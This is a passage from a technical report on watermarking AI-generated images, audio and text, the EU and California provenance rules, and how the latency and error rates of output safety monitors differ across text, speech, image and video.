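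P = [C(48, 40) + C(48, 41) + … + C(48, 48)] / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 0.00000165

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of 48. This is about 1.7 in a million, or roughly 1,650 false matches in a billion unmarked images.

The table compares three thresholds. Its last column assumes that editing leaves each bit of a real watermark readable with a probability of 90%, again independently:

| Bits that must agree | False matches per billion unmarked images | Marked images detected |
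|---|---|---|
| 36 of 48 | about 359,000 | 99.9% |
| 40 of 48 | about 1,650 | 95% |
| 44 of 48 | about 0.8 | 47% |

These figures hold only if the bits behave like independent fair coins, and Gowal and colleagues warn that they usually don't. If a common texture, such as brickwork, pushed many bits towards the expected sequence, pictures of brick walls would produce far more false matches than the formula predicts.

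They prefer to compare the detection score with the scores of n images known to be unmarked:

p = (1 + number of unmarked images that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

The system reports a watermark when p is at or below the chosen false-positive limit. Like the threshold that Cao and colleagues set for live video, this test requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed. With n unmarked images for comparison, p cannot be smaller than 1 / (n + 1), so a company that wants a limit of one in a million needs about a million unmarked images similar to the ones it will check. Google's researchers also make the same comparison with marked images, so the system can give no verdict when the evidence is unclear.

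### Do image watermarks survive editing?

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version of SynthID-Image that Google offers to partners, against several published watermarks. They marked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 kinds of edit that are available on an ordinary phone or computer, including rotation, compression, colour filters and added text. They set each detector's threshold to give an average false-positive rate of 0.1% on the strongest edits. The table shows the share of marked images that four of the detectors recognised:

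| Edits | SynthID-O | WAM | Video Seal 1.0 | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 99.98% | 100% |
| All 30 kinds, random strength | 99.98% | 90.6% | 88.8% | 72.5% |
| Changes of shape or position, random strength | 99.98% | 84.3% | 67.6% | 25.5% |
| Several edits together, maximum strength | 98.1% | 56.0% | 31.2% | 27.5% |

All four watermarks work on unedited images, so a test without edits would be almost useless for judging how useful they are online. StegaStamp survived nearly all the colour changes and all the added noise, but failed on most changes of shape or position. It also left the most visible flaws of any watermark in the study.

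SynthID-O's lead is large, but Google DeepMind chose the edits and ran the test itself. It trains its watermarks to survive a wide range of edits, probably including many of those in the test, while the competing developers trained theirs on other sets of edits. Outsiders can't easily repeat the comparison because Google provides SynthID-O through partnerships.

The 0.1% false-positive rate is also much higher than in the 48-bit example. A platform that checked a billion unmarked images at that rate would wrongly report a watermark on a million of them. It would need a stricter threshold, and the study doesn't show how many marked images SynthID-O would then miss.

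Reading the payload is harder than detecting the mark. SynthID-O's payload has 136 bits, and after random edits the decoder read 99.59% of them correctly. If the errors were independent, it would read the whole payload correctly only 57% of the time. The true figure should be higher, because errors probably cluster in the most heavily edited images. A service that needs the exact payload would still want to store some of it more than once. On the hardest combinations of edits, the researchers detected 98% of marks with a separate detection score, but only about 92% by counting matching bits.

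People may also deliberately remove a watermark to hide where a picture came from, or forge one, for example to make others dismiss a genuine photograph as AI-generated. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and try to make attacks difficult. Attacks become easier when a company publishes the encoder or decoder. To guard against forgery, a company can also check whether the picture matches a stored fingerprint of something its generator produced. But storing fingerprints costs money, and false matches become more common as the database grows.

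### Audio watermarks and new kinds of compression

Audio watermarks generally survive compression in familiar formats such as MP3, but they often fail when a neural codec compresses the recording. A neural codec reduces sound to a short series of learned codes and then generates the sound again from them. It isn't designed to preserve inaudible details, and a watermark has to be stored in those details so that listeners don't hear it.

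*Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) introduces DeltaMark, a watermark designed for this problem, and compares it with two existing ones, AudioSeal and WavMark. The figures are the shares of marked clips that each detector recognised:

| Compression | DeltaMark | AudioSeal | WavMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 100% | 100% | 96.7% |
| AAC | 100% | 100% | 100% |
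| DAC, a neural codec, at the highest setting tested | 99.5% | 91.0% | 0% |
| DAC, at the lowest setting tested | 96.5% | 55.2% | 0% |
| TiCodec, another neural codec | 6.9% | 0% | 0% |

DeltaMark was trained with a different neural codec, and some of its robustness carried over to DAC but not to TiCodec. It also had a false-positive rate of 0.2% to 1.0% in these tests, while the other two detectors raised no false alarms, so part of its advantage may come from a lower threshold.

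Ordinary editing can also prevent a watermark from being detected. In *CRAW* (2026), which introduces another watermark, AudioSeal had an F1 score of 0.995 after the researchers cut a piece from the middle or end of a clip, but only 0.10 after they cut the beginning. WavMark scored below 0.05 after each of the three cuts, so its detector missed almost every marked clip. One possible reason is that the detector could no longer locate the start of the hidden message. An older method, TimbreWatermark, scored 0.99 in each case, and CRAW's own watermark did about as well. People often cut off the start of a recording, so a developer could easily choose a watermark that survives compression but is lost in everyday use.

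The researchers in both studies were independent of the makers of AudioSeal and WavMark, but they were promoting their own watermarks. Their choice of tests could have exaggerated their lead, but it can't easily explain a detection rate of zero, so the failures are more informative than the rankings.

Some speech generators build sound from tokens, much as language models build text, and a watermark can use these tokens. *Hidden in Plain Tokens* (2026) tests a new watermark of this kind on two generators, Spark-TTS and CosyVoice3. It reports p-values, the probability that unmarked speech would look at least as marked as the clip. The new watermark's average p-value was below one in a trillion on both generators. An existing method averaged about two in a billion on Spark-TTS, which is still strong evidence, but three in a hundred on CosyVoice3, which is much weaker evidence.

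If the test's assumptions are right, the p-values of speech clips with no watermark should average about 0.5. They did for Spark-TTS, but the average for CosyVoice3 was 0.19. Unmarked speech from CosyVoice3 seems to look more watermarked than expected, which is the same danger as in the 48-bit example. A threshold based on the formula alone could produce more false alarms than intended.

### Why text has less room for a mark

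A 512 by 512 pixel image contains 786,432 colour values, and an encoder can change nearly all of them slightly without anyone noticing. A short answer from a language model might have 200 tokens, and a watermark has to influence which words the model generates because it can't change a word slightly.

In one common method, a secret key divides the possible tokens into two halves at every step, and the model slightly favours one half. The detector uses the key to count the favoured tokens. Without a watermark, about half should be favoured. If a text has T tokens and G of them are favoured, the detector calculates

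z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

A high z means that the count is unlikely to be an accident. Suppose the watermark raises the share of favoured tokens to 60%:

| Text | Favoured tokens | Chance of at least as many without a watermark |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 120 | about 0.3% |
| 1,000 tokens | 600 | less than one in a billion |
| 1,000 tokens, half of them replaced by a paraphrase | 550 | about 0.1% |

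The longer text gives much stronger evidence even though its share of favoured tokens is the same. Paraphrasing weakens the evidence because the new words fall in the favoured half only by chance. It can do more damage than in this example because many methods use the preceding words to divide the tokens, so changing one word also affects how the detector counts the next. A paraphrase may be just as useful to a reader as the original, whereas changing half of an image's content would usually produce a different picture.

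Predictable text is even harder to watermark. If a user asks for the first line of a famous speech, only one next word is correct at each point, so the model cannot favour another. Gowal and colleagues say that text watermarks automatically leave such passages unmarked, and they suggest leaving almost uniform images unmarked too.

Plain text also has nowhere to store metadata, so when someone copies an answer into an email, only the words go with it. Text monitoring is ahead of monitoring in other media in several respects, but images are easier to trace after release.

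### What OpenAI uses, and what can happen at runtime

When OpenAI launched Sora 2 in 2025, it attached C2PA metadata to every video the model generated and put a moving, visible watermark on those that people downloaded from the website or app. It also had internal tools to help judge whether a video or sound recording came from its products. Viewers can recognise a visible mark without special software, but Gowal and colleagues consider such marks ineffective because neural networks can now remove them.

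For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI combines C2PA metadata with Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark, which covers pictures made through ChatGPT, the coding product Codex and OpenAI's developer service. Using both makes sense because they fail in different ways. The signed C2PA record can hold plenty of detail and is very hard to match by accident, but it is easily lost. The watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot, though it holds little information and sometimes gives a false match. OpenAI publishes no error rates for the combination and doesn't specify the version of SynthID, so the results for SynthID-O may not apply.

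Watermarks are added at runtime, and Google aims to keep the extra time below 10% of the time needed to generate the content. An image encoder like SynthID's can only mark a finished picture, but a service can mark parts of an audio or video file while it generates the rest.

Watermarks and provenance records can also help a service filter inputs. When a user uploads a picture for editing, the service can check it for metadata and a watermark before it starts. A voice-cloning service could check a consent recording in the same way. A speech generator's watermark would be strong evidence that the speaker had not recorded the statement. But many generators add no mark that the service can read, so a recording without one would still need the usual checks.

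A service should be more careful about relaxing a check because of a mark. If it allowed more extensive edits to pictures of fictional people and accepted a watermark as proof that a person was fictional, an attacker would have a reason to forge the mark on a real person's photograph. Even a genuine watermark wouldn't prove that the person was fictional, because an AI-generated picture can show a real person. The content monitor therefore still has to check the edited picture.

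The absence of a mark is weak evidence that content is not AI-generated. Suppose half the pictures on a platform are AI-generated and 60% of those carry a mark that the platform can read. Even with a perfect detector, about 29% of the pictures without a readable mark would still be AI-generated. Gowal and colleagues expect platforms and search engines to check content far more often than generators create it, so detector speed matters a great deal. They mention the option of running detectors in a cascade, starting with the fastest, which are less robust to edits.

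### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark audio, image, video and text outputs in a machine-readable way and make them detectable as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

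The Act doesn't prescribe a technique, but companies that sign the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) generally agree to use two layers, digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique yet meets all the requirements. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC, a standards body for the news media, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the code's description of signed metadata.

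For plain text, the code requires only a watermark, and it exempts texts of 200 tokens or fewer. It accepts that text watermarks may be less reliable, so companies may restrict their text detectors to verified experts such as researchers, journalists and regulators. In the example above, about one in 350 unmarked texts would reach the same level as the 200-token text, so a public detector could lead to many false accusations against students or writers.

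Detectors for other media must generally be free to use, and open to the public if the public may see the content. Signatories must also try to preserve the metadata on material that users upload, so reading provenance becomes part of handling a request. They may not offer tools intended to remove the marks.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as a way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that choose other methods have to show that these are adequate. The Commission's list of signatories includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

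From 2 December 2026, a separate rule in the 2026 regulation prohibits putting an AI system on the market if it is intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. The regulation gives output controls and content classification as examples of safeguards, and a provider can't satisfy the rule by watermarking the images.

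California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026, covers AI-generated images, video and audio but not text. At first it applied only to generators with more than a million monthly users. Providers had to embed a hidden disclosure in the content. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explained before the law took effect that the disclosure had to convey the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, where feasible and reasonable. Providers also had to offer a detection tool and let users add a visible label. The penalty was $5,000 per violation, and each day counted as a separate violation.

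California changed the law within weeks. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that a new act, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September 2026. The act removed the threshold of a million users, so the law now applies, with some exemptions, to anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California. It also rewrote the duties on detection, provenance and licensing. In August, TechInformed reported that the bill would replace the earlier detection tool with one for verifying disclosures, allow producers to use other companies' tools, and end the duty to offer a visible label.

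AB 853, an amendment passed in 2025, extended the California law beyond the companies that make generators. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must detect provenance data and disclose it to users, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*. From 1 January 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices must have their devices embed a hidden record of origin by default, which would provide evidence that genuine photographs and recordings are authentic.

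## How much time does a monitor have in each medium?

A watermark can still be useful months after release, but an output monitor prevents harm only if it reaches a verdict before the user receives the content. That deadline comes at a different moment in each medium:

| Medium | Deadline | What the service can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The screen displays a word | Delete the text, though the user may have read or copied it |
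| Speech | The loudspeaker plays a sound | Interrupt, correct the statement or end the call |
| Image or finished video | The user receives the file | Remove copies from its own platform |
| Live video | The service releases a chunk | Withhold later chunks |

A text monitor can flag an answer after it starts to appear and still remove most of it unread, because a model can write much faster than the user reads. Suppose the model writes 60 words a second and the user reads four. After five seconds, the screen shows 300 words and the user has read 20. Removing the text doesn't help against someone who wants weapons instructions and records the screen. Speech allows no such margin, because people hear a sound as soon as it plays. Images normally allow the most time, but if a service displays rough previews while a picture forms, the monitor must act before the first preview appears.

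Monitoring can delay the first output, cause pauses later or use more computation, and a service can often reduce one of these without reducing the others. For instance, SentGuard delays a text answer far less when it runs its checks while the model is writing, but it makes the same number of checks.

Stopping early also saves some computing. Yu and colleagues found that, on harmful answers, SentGuard needed only 5% to 27% of the tokens to reach its verdict, depending on the test set, and saved 64 to 451 tokens per answer. As with images, an ordinary service would save little this way.

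### How quickly people expect a spoken reply

Conversation leaves the least time for a check. According to *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, the most common gap between two speakers is about 200 milliseconds, and 70% to 82% of speaker changes take less than 500. In a ten-language study described in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, answers to yes-or-no questions began after 7 milliseconds on average in Japanese and 469 in Danish.

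People can reply quickly in conversation even though preparing a sentence from scratch takes well over a second. *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* explains that they start planning a reply while the other person is still talking. An input filter can similarly check the user's words before the turn ends, but an output monitor can't start until the model has produced something to check.

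In 2024 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o responded to speech in 320 milliseconds on average and 232 at its fastest. Delays for newer models depend heavily on the test. The table shows average delays, in seconds, for three open full-duplex models. The first column comes from Full-Duplex-Bench, a public test of short exchanges, as cited in *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026). The other two come from *M3-DuplexBench* (Fukuda, Ando and colleagues, 2026), which tested the same models on longer conversations.

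| Model | Short exchanges | Longer casual conversation | Longer question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| Moshi | 0.27 | 1.60 | 1.79 |
| Freeze-Omni | 0.95 | 2.66 | 2.24 |

The short test probably understates the models' delays. *Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics* (2026) points out that it records a delay of zero whenever a model starts talking before the user has finished. The longer test may overstate the delays, because Fukuda and colleagues think they may lengthen when the recorded user can't react to what the model says. In the short test, two commercial systems, Gemini Live 2.0 and GPT-Realtime, had delays of 1.30 and 1.47 seconds.

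The model accounts for only part of the delay. *HiThink Turn* (2026) describes a module that decides when a voice system should speak. The model's delay averaged 0.16 seconds, and the complete system's delay averaged 0.63 seconds.

Agora, a company that sells technology for live audio, timed ChatGPT's voice modes from the end of the user's speech to the first audible reply. GPT-Live's median delay was 205 milliseconds shorter than the older Advanced Voice Mode's, and Agora's figures imply a new median of about one second. Consistency improved more. One in ten of the older system's replies took more than 2.3 seconds, whereas GPT-Live's 90th percentile was 104 milliseconds above its median. A monitor that was occasionally slow would bring back the long waits that GPT-Live removed.

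### When the system can generate speech in advance

Some systems, such as a synthesiser that reads out a finished text, can produce speech faster than it plays. The service can use the extra time to check the speech that comes next.

Suppose a system generates speech four times faster than playback, and a monitor needs 1.4 seconds to check a two-second segment. The system produces the first segment in 0.5 seconds, so the first sound can play after 0.5 + 1.4 = 1.9 seconds. If the monitor checks one segment at a time, the schedule from the start of generation is:

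| Segment | Generated by | Checked by | Needed for playback at | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 s | 1.9 s | 1.9 s | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 s | 3.3 s | 3.9 s | 0.6 s |
| 3 | 1.5 s | 4.7 s | 5.9 s | 1.2 s |
| 4 | 2.0 s | 6.1 s | 7.9 s | 1.8 s |

The user waits only once, at the start. After that, each check takes 0.6 seconds less than the segment takes to play, so the system builds up spare time that can absorb an occasional slow check.

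For a segment that lasts d seconds, a generator that runs g times faster than playback and a check that takes c seconds, the wait for the first sound is

d / g + c

If g is at least 1 and checks run one at a time, playback continues without pauses as long as c is no greater than d. The same rule applies to live video, where Cao and colleagues' check takes 322 milliseconds, less than the three quarters of a second a chunk takes to play.

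Shorter segments reduce the initial wait only slightly. With one-second segments and a check that still takes 1.4 seconds, the first sound would play after 1.65 seconds instead of 1.9. But each check would take longer than its segment, causing a pause of 0.4 seconds after every second of speech. Running two checks at once would remove the pauses but require more hardware. The monitor would also make twice as many checks, each on less audio, and speaker verification is much less accurate on one second of speech than on two.

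Deciding where a segment should end is also harder in audio. SentGuard divides text at punctuation, but Yu and colleagues note that harm in audio may develop continuously, without clear sentence boundaries. Cutting every two seconds will sometimes split a harmful sentence. The monitor could reprocess all the audio so far at each cut, but this takes more computing. For a 20-second reply in ten segments, it would process 2 + 4 + … + 20 = 110 seconds of audio instead of 20, unless it stored its earlier results.

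### Are current audio monitors fast enough?

The 1.4 seconds in the example is close to the 1.423 seconds per clip that Kang and colleagues report for AudioGuard. They report 3.245 seconds for Gemini 3 and 2.542 for GPT-Audio. They ran AudioGuard on their own graphics processor but reached the other two models through their makers' online services, so those two times include sending the clip over the internet and any wait for a free machine. The comparison shows roughly how long a customer would wait, but not which monitor needs less computing.

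If checks took the same time on two-second segments, the first sound would play after 3.0 seconds with GPT-Audio and 3.7 with Gemini 3. Each check would take longer than the segment itself, so a service would have to run at least two checks at once to avoid pauses. Two smaller open models, Gemma 3 and Audio Flamingo 3, took 0.8 and 1.0 seconds but were right on only about half of the test clips.

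AudioGuard's two branches can run at the same time, so the slower one determines the delay. Kang and colleagues suggest that a service could run only the branch it needs. For example, a voice-cloning service that only has to recognise protected voices could skip the transcript. But even a monitor twice as fast as AudioGuard would take longer than the usual gap between two human speakers.

### When speech is made as it plays

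A full-duplex model can't prepare a long reply in advance, because it has to respond to what the user does while it is talking. The system in *An LLM Is All You Need* has one part that chooses the words and another that turns them into sound. It works in 80-millisecond frames, and both parts must finish their work on each frame within that time. Otherwise, frames queue up and the delay keeps growing. A 1.4-second check lasts more than 17 frames.

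Holding back two-second segments would work badly here. The system would need two seconds to generate the first segment and 1.4 to check it, so every reply would start 3.4 seconds late. Each new segment takes as long to generate as the last one takes to play, so the system would build up no reserve, and a single slow check would cause a pause. The user's reactions would also reach the model more than three seconds after it had produced the words that prompted them.

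A text monitor does have a little time in this system, because the part that makes the sound receives each word three frames, or 240 milliseconds, before producing it as sound. The researchers found that clear speech requires some lead, since a speech recogniser made almost four times as many errors with none as with four frames. A text monitor could run during the same interval without adding to the delay, and SentGuard's 36-millisecond check would fit. But the monitor would be only about a word ahead of the sound, and it couldn't check the tone. Six frames made the speech no clearer than four, so a lead longer than four frames would benefit only the monitor, and each extra frame would delay the reply by another 80 milliseconds.

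A monitor can also gain time by forecasting harm. StreamGuard, a text monitor introduced in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), estimates from an unfinished answer how harmful its likely continuations are. It stopped more harmful answers in time than a comparable monitor trained to recognise the point where an answer becomes unsafe. In speech, forecasting a few words ahead could give the monitor another second or more, although a false alarm would cut off a harmless sentence.

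OpenAI designed GPT-Live to avoid holding speech back. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain that every audio frame has to arrive on schedule and that they minimised buffering throughout the system. Slower work, such as consulting a larger model, runs separately so that it can't interrupt the sound.

Uberti and Malkani add that parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still work on separate turns, so a server divides the continuous conversation into messages. It makes each message final only after identifying the speaker with reasonable confidence. A check that waits for a finished message comes too late to stop the words in it. The live checks described in the GPT-Live system card act during the conversation, but OpenAI doesn't report how much unsafe speech a user typically hears before a check interrupts it.

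### Hold, release in batches or interrupt

A service can hold the whole reply until a check finishes, release it in small batches, or play it immediately and interrupt if the monitor finds a violation. The table compares these options for a 20-second reply, with the same 1.4-second check. It assumes that the monitor judges every segment correctly and that checking the whole reply takes no longer than checking one segment. The second assumption favors holding the whole reply.

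| Option | Speech generated four times faster than playback | Speech generated as it plays |
|---|---|---|
| Hold everything | 6.4-second wait, no harmful speech heard | 21.4-second wait, no harmful speech heard |
| Release two-second segments | 1.9-second wait, no harmful speech heard | 3.4-second wait, no harmful speech heard |
| Release first and interrupt | No added wait, up to 1.9 seconds of harmful speech heard | No added wait, up to 3.4 seconds of harmful speech heard |

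If the system generates speech ahead of playback, a monitor that interrupts playback lets the user hear harmful speech mainly at the start of the reply. The user could hear 1.9 seconds of the first segment if it is harmful, 1.3 seconds of the second or 0.7 seconds of the third. From the fifth segment on, the monitor finishes checking each segment before it plays. In a full-duplex system, the user could hear up to 3.4 seconds of a harmful segment at any point in the call.

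Real monitors' mistakes also depend on how much of the reply they have heard. A monitor that holds everything can judge the complete reply, while one that releases batches may pass several harmless-sounding segments before their combined meaning becomes clear. Once playback has started, a false alarm cuts the reply off in the middle of a sentence, whereas a service that is still holding the reply can replace it before the user hears anything.

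Whether it is better to interrupt content or hold it for checking depends on how quickly the harm is done. At two and a half words a second, 1.9 seconds of speech is about five words, which is enough for a slur or a threat but not for useful instructions on making a weapon. Interrupting therefore works better against harm that builds up over a long answer. For harm that happens in a moment, such as a sexual image of a real person, the service has to hold the content until the monitor has checked it. This is easy with pictures and finished videos, because people already expect to wait for them and a check of a second or two adds little to the wait.

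GPT-Live already keeps a conversation going while a larger model works on a difficult question. A voice service could similarly cover part of the wait by playing a short, pre-approved phrase while it checks the first segment of an answer. This would become tiresome if it happened before every reply.

With a cascade like the one Cao and colleagues built for live video, the service would hold only the segments that a fast probe flagged. Most users would notice no delay, and a false alarm by the probe would cause a pause of a second or two.

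## Do audio, image and video monitors make more errors than text monitors?

The published error rates can't answer this question directly, because almost every one comes from a different kind of test. The table sets the main figures from the earlier sections side by side:

| Medium | System | Date | What was counted | Test material | Violations caught or missed | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
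| Text | Claude's production monitors | January 2026 | Queries | Ordinary traffic | Not published | At most about 0.05% |
| Text | SentGuard | 2026 | Answers | Five test sets | 90.5% caught within two sentences | 7.4% |
| Speech | GPT-4o's voice classifier | August 2024 | Conversations | Wrong voices collected by OpenAI | 100% caught | Not published |
| Speech | GPT-Live's live checks | July 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
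| Speech | ToxiAlert | 2026 | Clips | Older collection of toxic speech | 80.9% caught | About 36% |
| Speech and other sounds | AudioGuard | April 2026 | Clips | Seven test sets | Not published | Not published |
| Images | ChatGPT Images 2.0, output check alone | April 2026 | Images | Adversarial prompts, standard mode | 87.3% caught | Not published |
| Images | ChatGPT Images 2.5, whole system | September 2026 | Prompts | Adversarial prompts | Unsafe image shown for 1.09% of prompts | Not published |
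| Images | Alibaba's classifier for finished images | September 2026 | Images | One generator, many borderline prompts | 95.5% caught | 8.8% |
| Video | Sora 2's output checks | September 2025 | Clips | Adversarial prompts | 95.1% to 99.7% caught, depending on category | 0.9% to 5.4% |
| Video | SafeLens | May 2026 | Clips | AI-generated test videos | Not published | 20.5% |
| Live video | Cao and colleagues' cascade | 2026 | Frames shown, streams interrupted | Harmful and harmless prompts | 2.35 harmful frames shown per stream, down from 46.25 | 0.4% |

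These rows don't form a ranking. The two text monitors differ by a factor of about 150 in the last column, mainly because they check different material for different kinds of harm. SentGuard wrongly blocks more than Sora 2's checks do in any category, but this doesn't show that text is harder to monitor than video.

The measured error rate also depends on the unit evaluated, such as a single frame or a whole stream. In the live-video test, the cascade removed about 95% of the harmful frames, but 19% of the streams from harmful prompts still showed some. Likewise, the output check on Images 2.0 caught fewer violations by itself than the output and prompt checks caught together.

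Of the six OpenAI and Anthropic systems in the table, only Sora 2 has both a recall and a false-positive rate. Either figure alone is of little use for judging a monitor's accuracy, so the missing figures limit what the table can show about the other five.

### OpenAI's comparisons with text

OpenAI provides the closest thing to a direct comparison of output monitors. It reports that the biological-risk monitor on ChatGPT Images 2.5 has recall and precision comparable to those of its live text monitors for the same risk. OpenAI built both and adapted its text policy for the images, so this comparison avoids several of the differences in the table.

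However, OpenAI gives no numbers for either monitor, so "comparable" could still allow a large difference. Even two monitors with equal recall and precision can have very different false-positive rates if their tests contain different shares of violations.

Biological risk may also be unusually easy for an image monitor to detect, because much of the danger is in text within the image. When OpenAI tested the generator's knowledge of biology, it had the generator write its reasoning and final answer inside a picture. A monitor that can read such a picture has much the same evidence as a text monitor. Being able to read text wouldn't help it recognise a sexual image of a real person.

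OpenAI reports that GPT-4o scored 0.95 for text and 0.93 for audio on safety, and 0.81 for text and 0.82 for audio on avoiding needless refusals. These scores don't show whether audio monitors make more errors than text monitors, because they measure the model's own answers rather than a monitor.

Refusal rates are a poor measure of how well a model detects harmful content. VoxSafeBench (Wang et al.) tested whether models would refuse harmful requests and, separately, whether they could recognise them as unsafe. Gemini 3 Flash recognised 78.4% of written English jailbreak prompts but refused only 17.4%. When spoken English requests involved passwords and similar secrets, it detected the sensitive content 98.0% of the time but disclosed it 88.8% of the time.

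The effect of switching from text to speech depends on the policy, even for refusals. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of openly harmful requests in written English and 92.1% in clear speech, but it leaked secrets such as passwords in 23.9% of written tests and 77.7% of clearly spoken ones.

### One monitor tested in several media

A fairer comparison would use the same monitor and the same policy throughout. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *OmniGuard*, and Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, each trained a single model to judge text, images, video and audio. *PGuard* applies one training method and one list of risks to text alone and to text with images. The table gives average F1 scores, mostly for judging what users submit:

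| Monitor | Text | Images, or text with images | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard, 7 billion parameters | 77.2% | 74.9% | 81.4% | 65.8% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni, 7 billion parameters | 82.0% | 92.4% | 81.2% | 86.0% |
| PGuard on a 9-billion-parameter model | 83.6% | 74.1% | Not tested | Not tested |
| PGuard on a 122-billion-parameter model | 83.5% | 80.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

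OmniGuard did best on video and worst on audio, while GuardReasoner-Omni did best on images and worst on video, so the media rank in nearly opposite orders for the two monitors. If some media were much harder than others for every monitor, the two orders should be more alike.

The choice of test sets explains much of the disagreement about audio. Both monitors did badly on MuTox, the collection of speech labelled for toxicity, with scores of 43.7% and 45.4%. But MuTox is one of only two audio sets in the OmniGuard study and one of five in the GuardReasoner-Omni study. GuardReasoner-Omni averaged 95% on its other four. It scored 100% on one of these, which uses AdvBench, a list of harmful requests. If that test included no harmless requests, a monitor that flagged everything would also have scored 100%.

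GuardReasoner-Omni may score high on images partly because its training data resembled the test data. Four of its five image test sets come from collections that also supplied training examples, compared with three of its nine text test sets.

The OmniGuard study includes what looks like a matched pair: a set of written test items called WildGuard, and a version converted to speech. OmniGuard's F1 score was 78.6% on the written set and 87.8% on the spoken one, as if speech were easier. But its accuracy was higher on the written set, at 92.4% against 89.2%. With A for accuracy, the two scores together give the share of all items that were violations and that the monitor caught:

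caught = F1 · (1 − A) / (2 · (1 − F1))

Violations make up between 14% and 22% of the written set and between 39% and 50% of the spoken one. The upper figures count every error as a missed violation. The ranges don't overlap, so the sets contain different mixtures of items or use different labels. Neither score measures the effect of turning text into speech.

PGuard seems to score higher on text, but the gap varies. In the version in the table, it shrinks from 9.5 points to 3.3 with the larger model. In another version, it is about ten points with both models. On multilingual tests, the table's version with the larger model scored 84.7% on text and 84.8% on text with images.

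PGuard also has separate thresholds for requests with and without images. On harmless material, the smaller model flagged 0.11% of requests with images and 3.76% of text-only requests. Most of the flags on text-only requests came from WildChat's real conversations, and some may have been correct. Some of the lower F1 score on images could therefore come from a higher threshold for flagging them rather than weaker recognition. The test sets also differ, and PGuard judges only requests and written answers, not generated images.

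Omni-UBench, the test of 15 models described in the section on transcripts, came closer to a matched comparison by presenting the same harmful requests in different media. Recall was slightly higher for speech than for text, but this is hard to interpret because some models also flagged silent clips.

*SafeGen-Bench* (2026) compares a text filter with an image filter on requests to make a video from a prompt and a starting picture. The text filter did better on self-harm, privacy and sexual content. In one example, the picture shows hands next to a knife, and only the prompt specifies whether they will chop vegetables or stab someone. The image filter can't detect harm that appears only in the prompt, so the result reflects where the harm was expressed more than how well each filter worked.

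Accuracy also varies within a single medium. When Kang and colleagues tested Gemini 3 on speech, its accuracy was about 58 percentage points higher for the words than for the voices. That gap is much larger than any gap between media in the table above, although a strict answer format accounts for part of it.

A monitor's error rate also depends on whether it was trained for the task. Llama Guard 3 Vision, which Meta built to monitor conversations about images, labelled every picture safe when Zhu, Wen and colleagues gave it images alone. Its F1 score was therefore zero, although its accuracy averaged 64% because most of the pictures were safe. A monitor trained on such images, described in *SingGuard* (2026), had an average F1 score of 91% on a different group of image tests.

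Training examples from every medium may matter less than this suggests. When Zhu, Wen and colleagues left one medium out of OmniGuard's training, its F1 score on that medium fell by no more than about three and a half points, and on audio it rose slightly.

### How far people agree on what breaks a rule

Every error rate treats some set of labels as the truth. For VoxSafeBench, three people and three language models labelled 480 responses from voice assistants. Wang and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

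κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

P is the observed rate of agreement and C is the rate expected by chance. The result was 0.78, which would mean that two judges agreed about 89% of the time if there were two equally common labels.

Agreement also depends on which audio cue people are labelling. In a separate check of 200 items, listeners recognised a child in the background in 99.0% of the relevant clips, but recognised the speaker's emotion in only 91.2%. Labels for a threatening tone are therefore likely to be less reliable than labels for a child's voice, even before anyone judges whether the clip breaks a rule.

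People can disagree even more about video. When Cao, Guo and colleagues showed people clips whose harm depended on the order of events, they chose to block only 70.6% of the time. A monitor that reproduced one typical viewer's decisions would therefore seem to miss about three in ten of these clips. For live video, the automatic labeller's measured precision depended heavily on whether arguable chunks counted as harmful.

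Wrong labels distort measured recall most when violations are rare. Suppose a test has 1,000 clips, 100 of them real violations, and the labels are wrong for 2% of the violations and 2% of the harmless clips. A perfect monitor flags all 100 violations, but only 98 of them are labelled as violations, along with 18 harmless clips. The monitor's measured recall is therefore 98 / 116, or about 84%. Its measured false-positive rate is 0.2%, about four times the refusal rate on Claude. If half the clips were violations, the same labelling error rate would give a measured recall of 98%.

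OpenAI says the automated labels in its Images 2.5 test may contain errors, but it doesn't estimate how many. If the grader mislabeled even one image in a hundred, an unsafe rate of 1.09% could change noticeably. This makes small differences between media hard to interpret.

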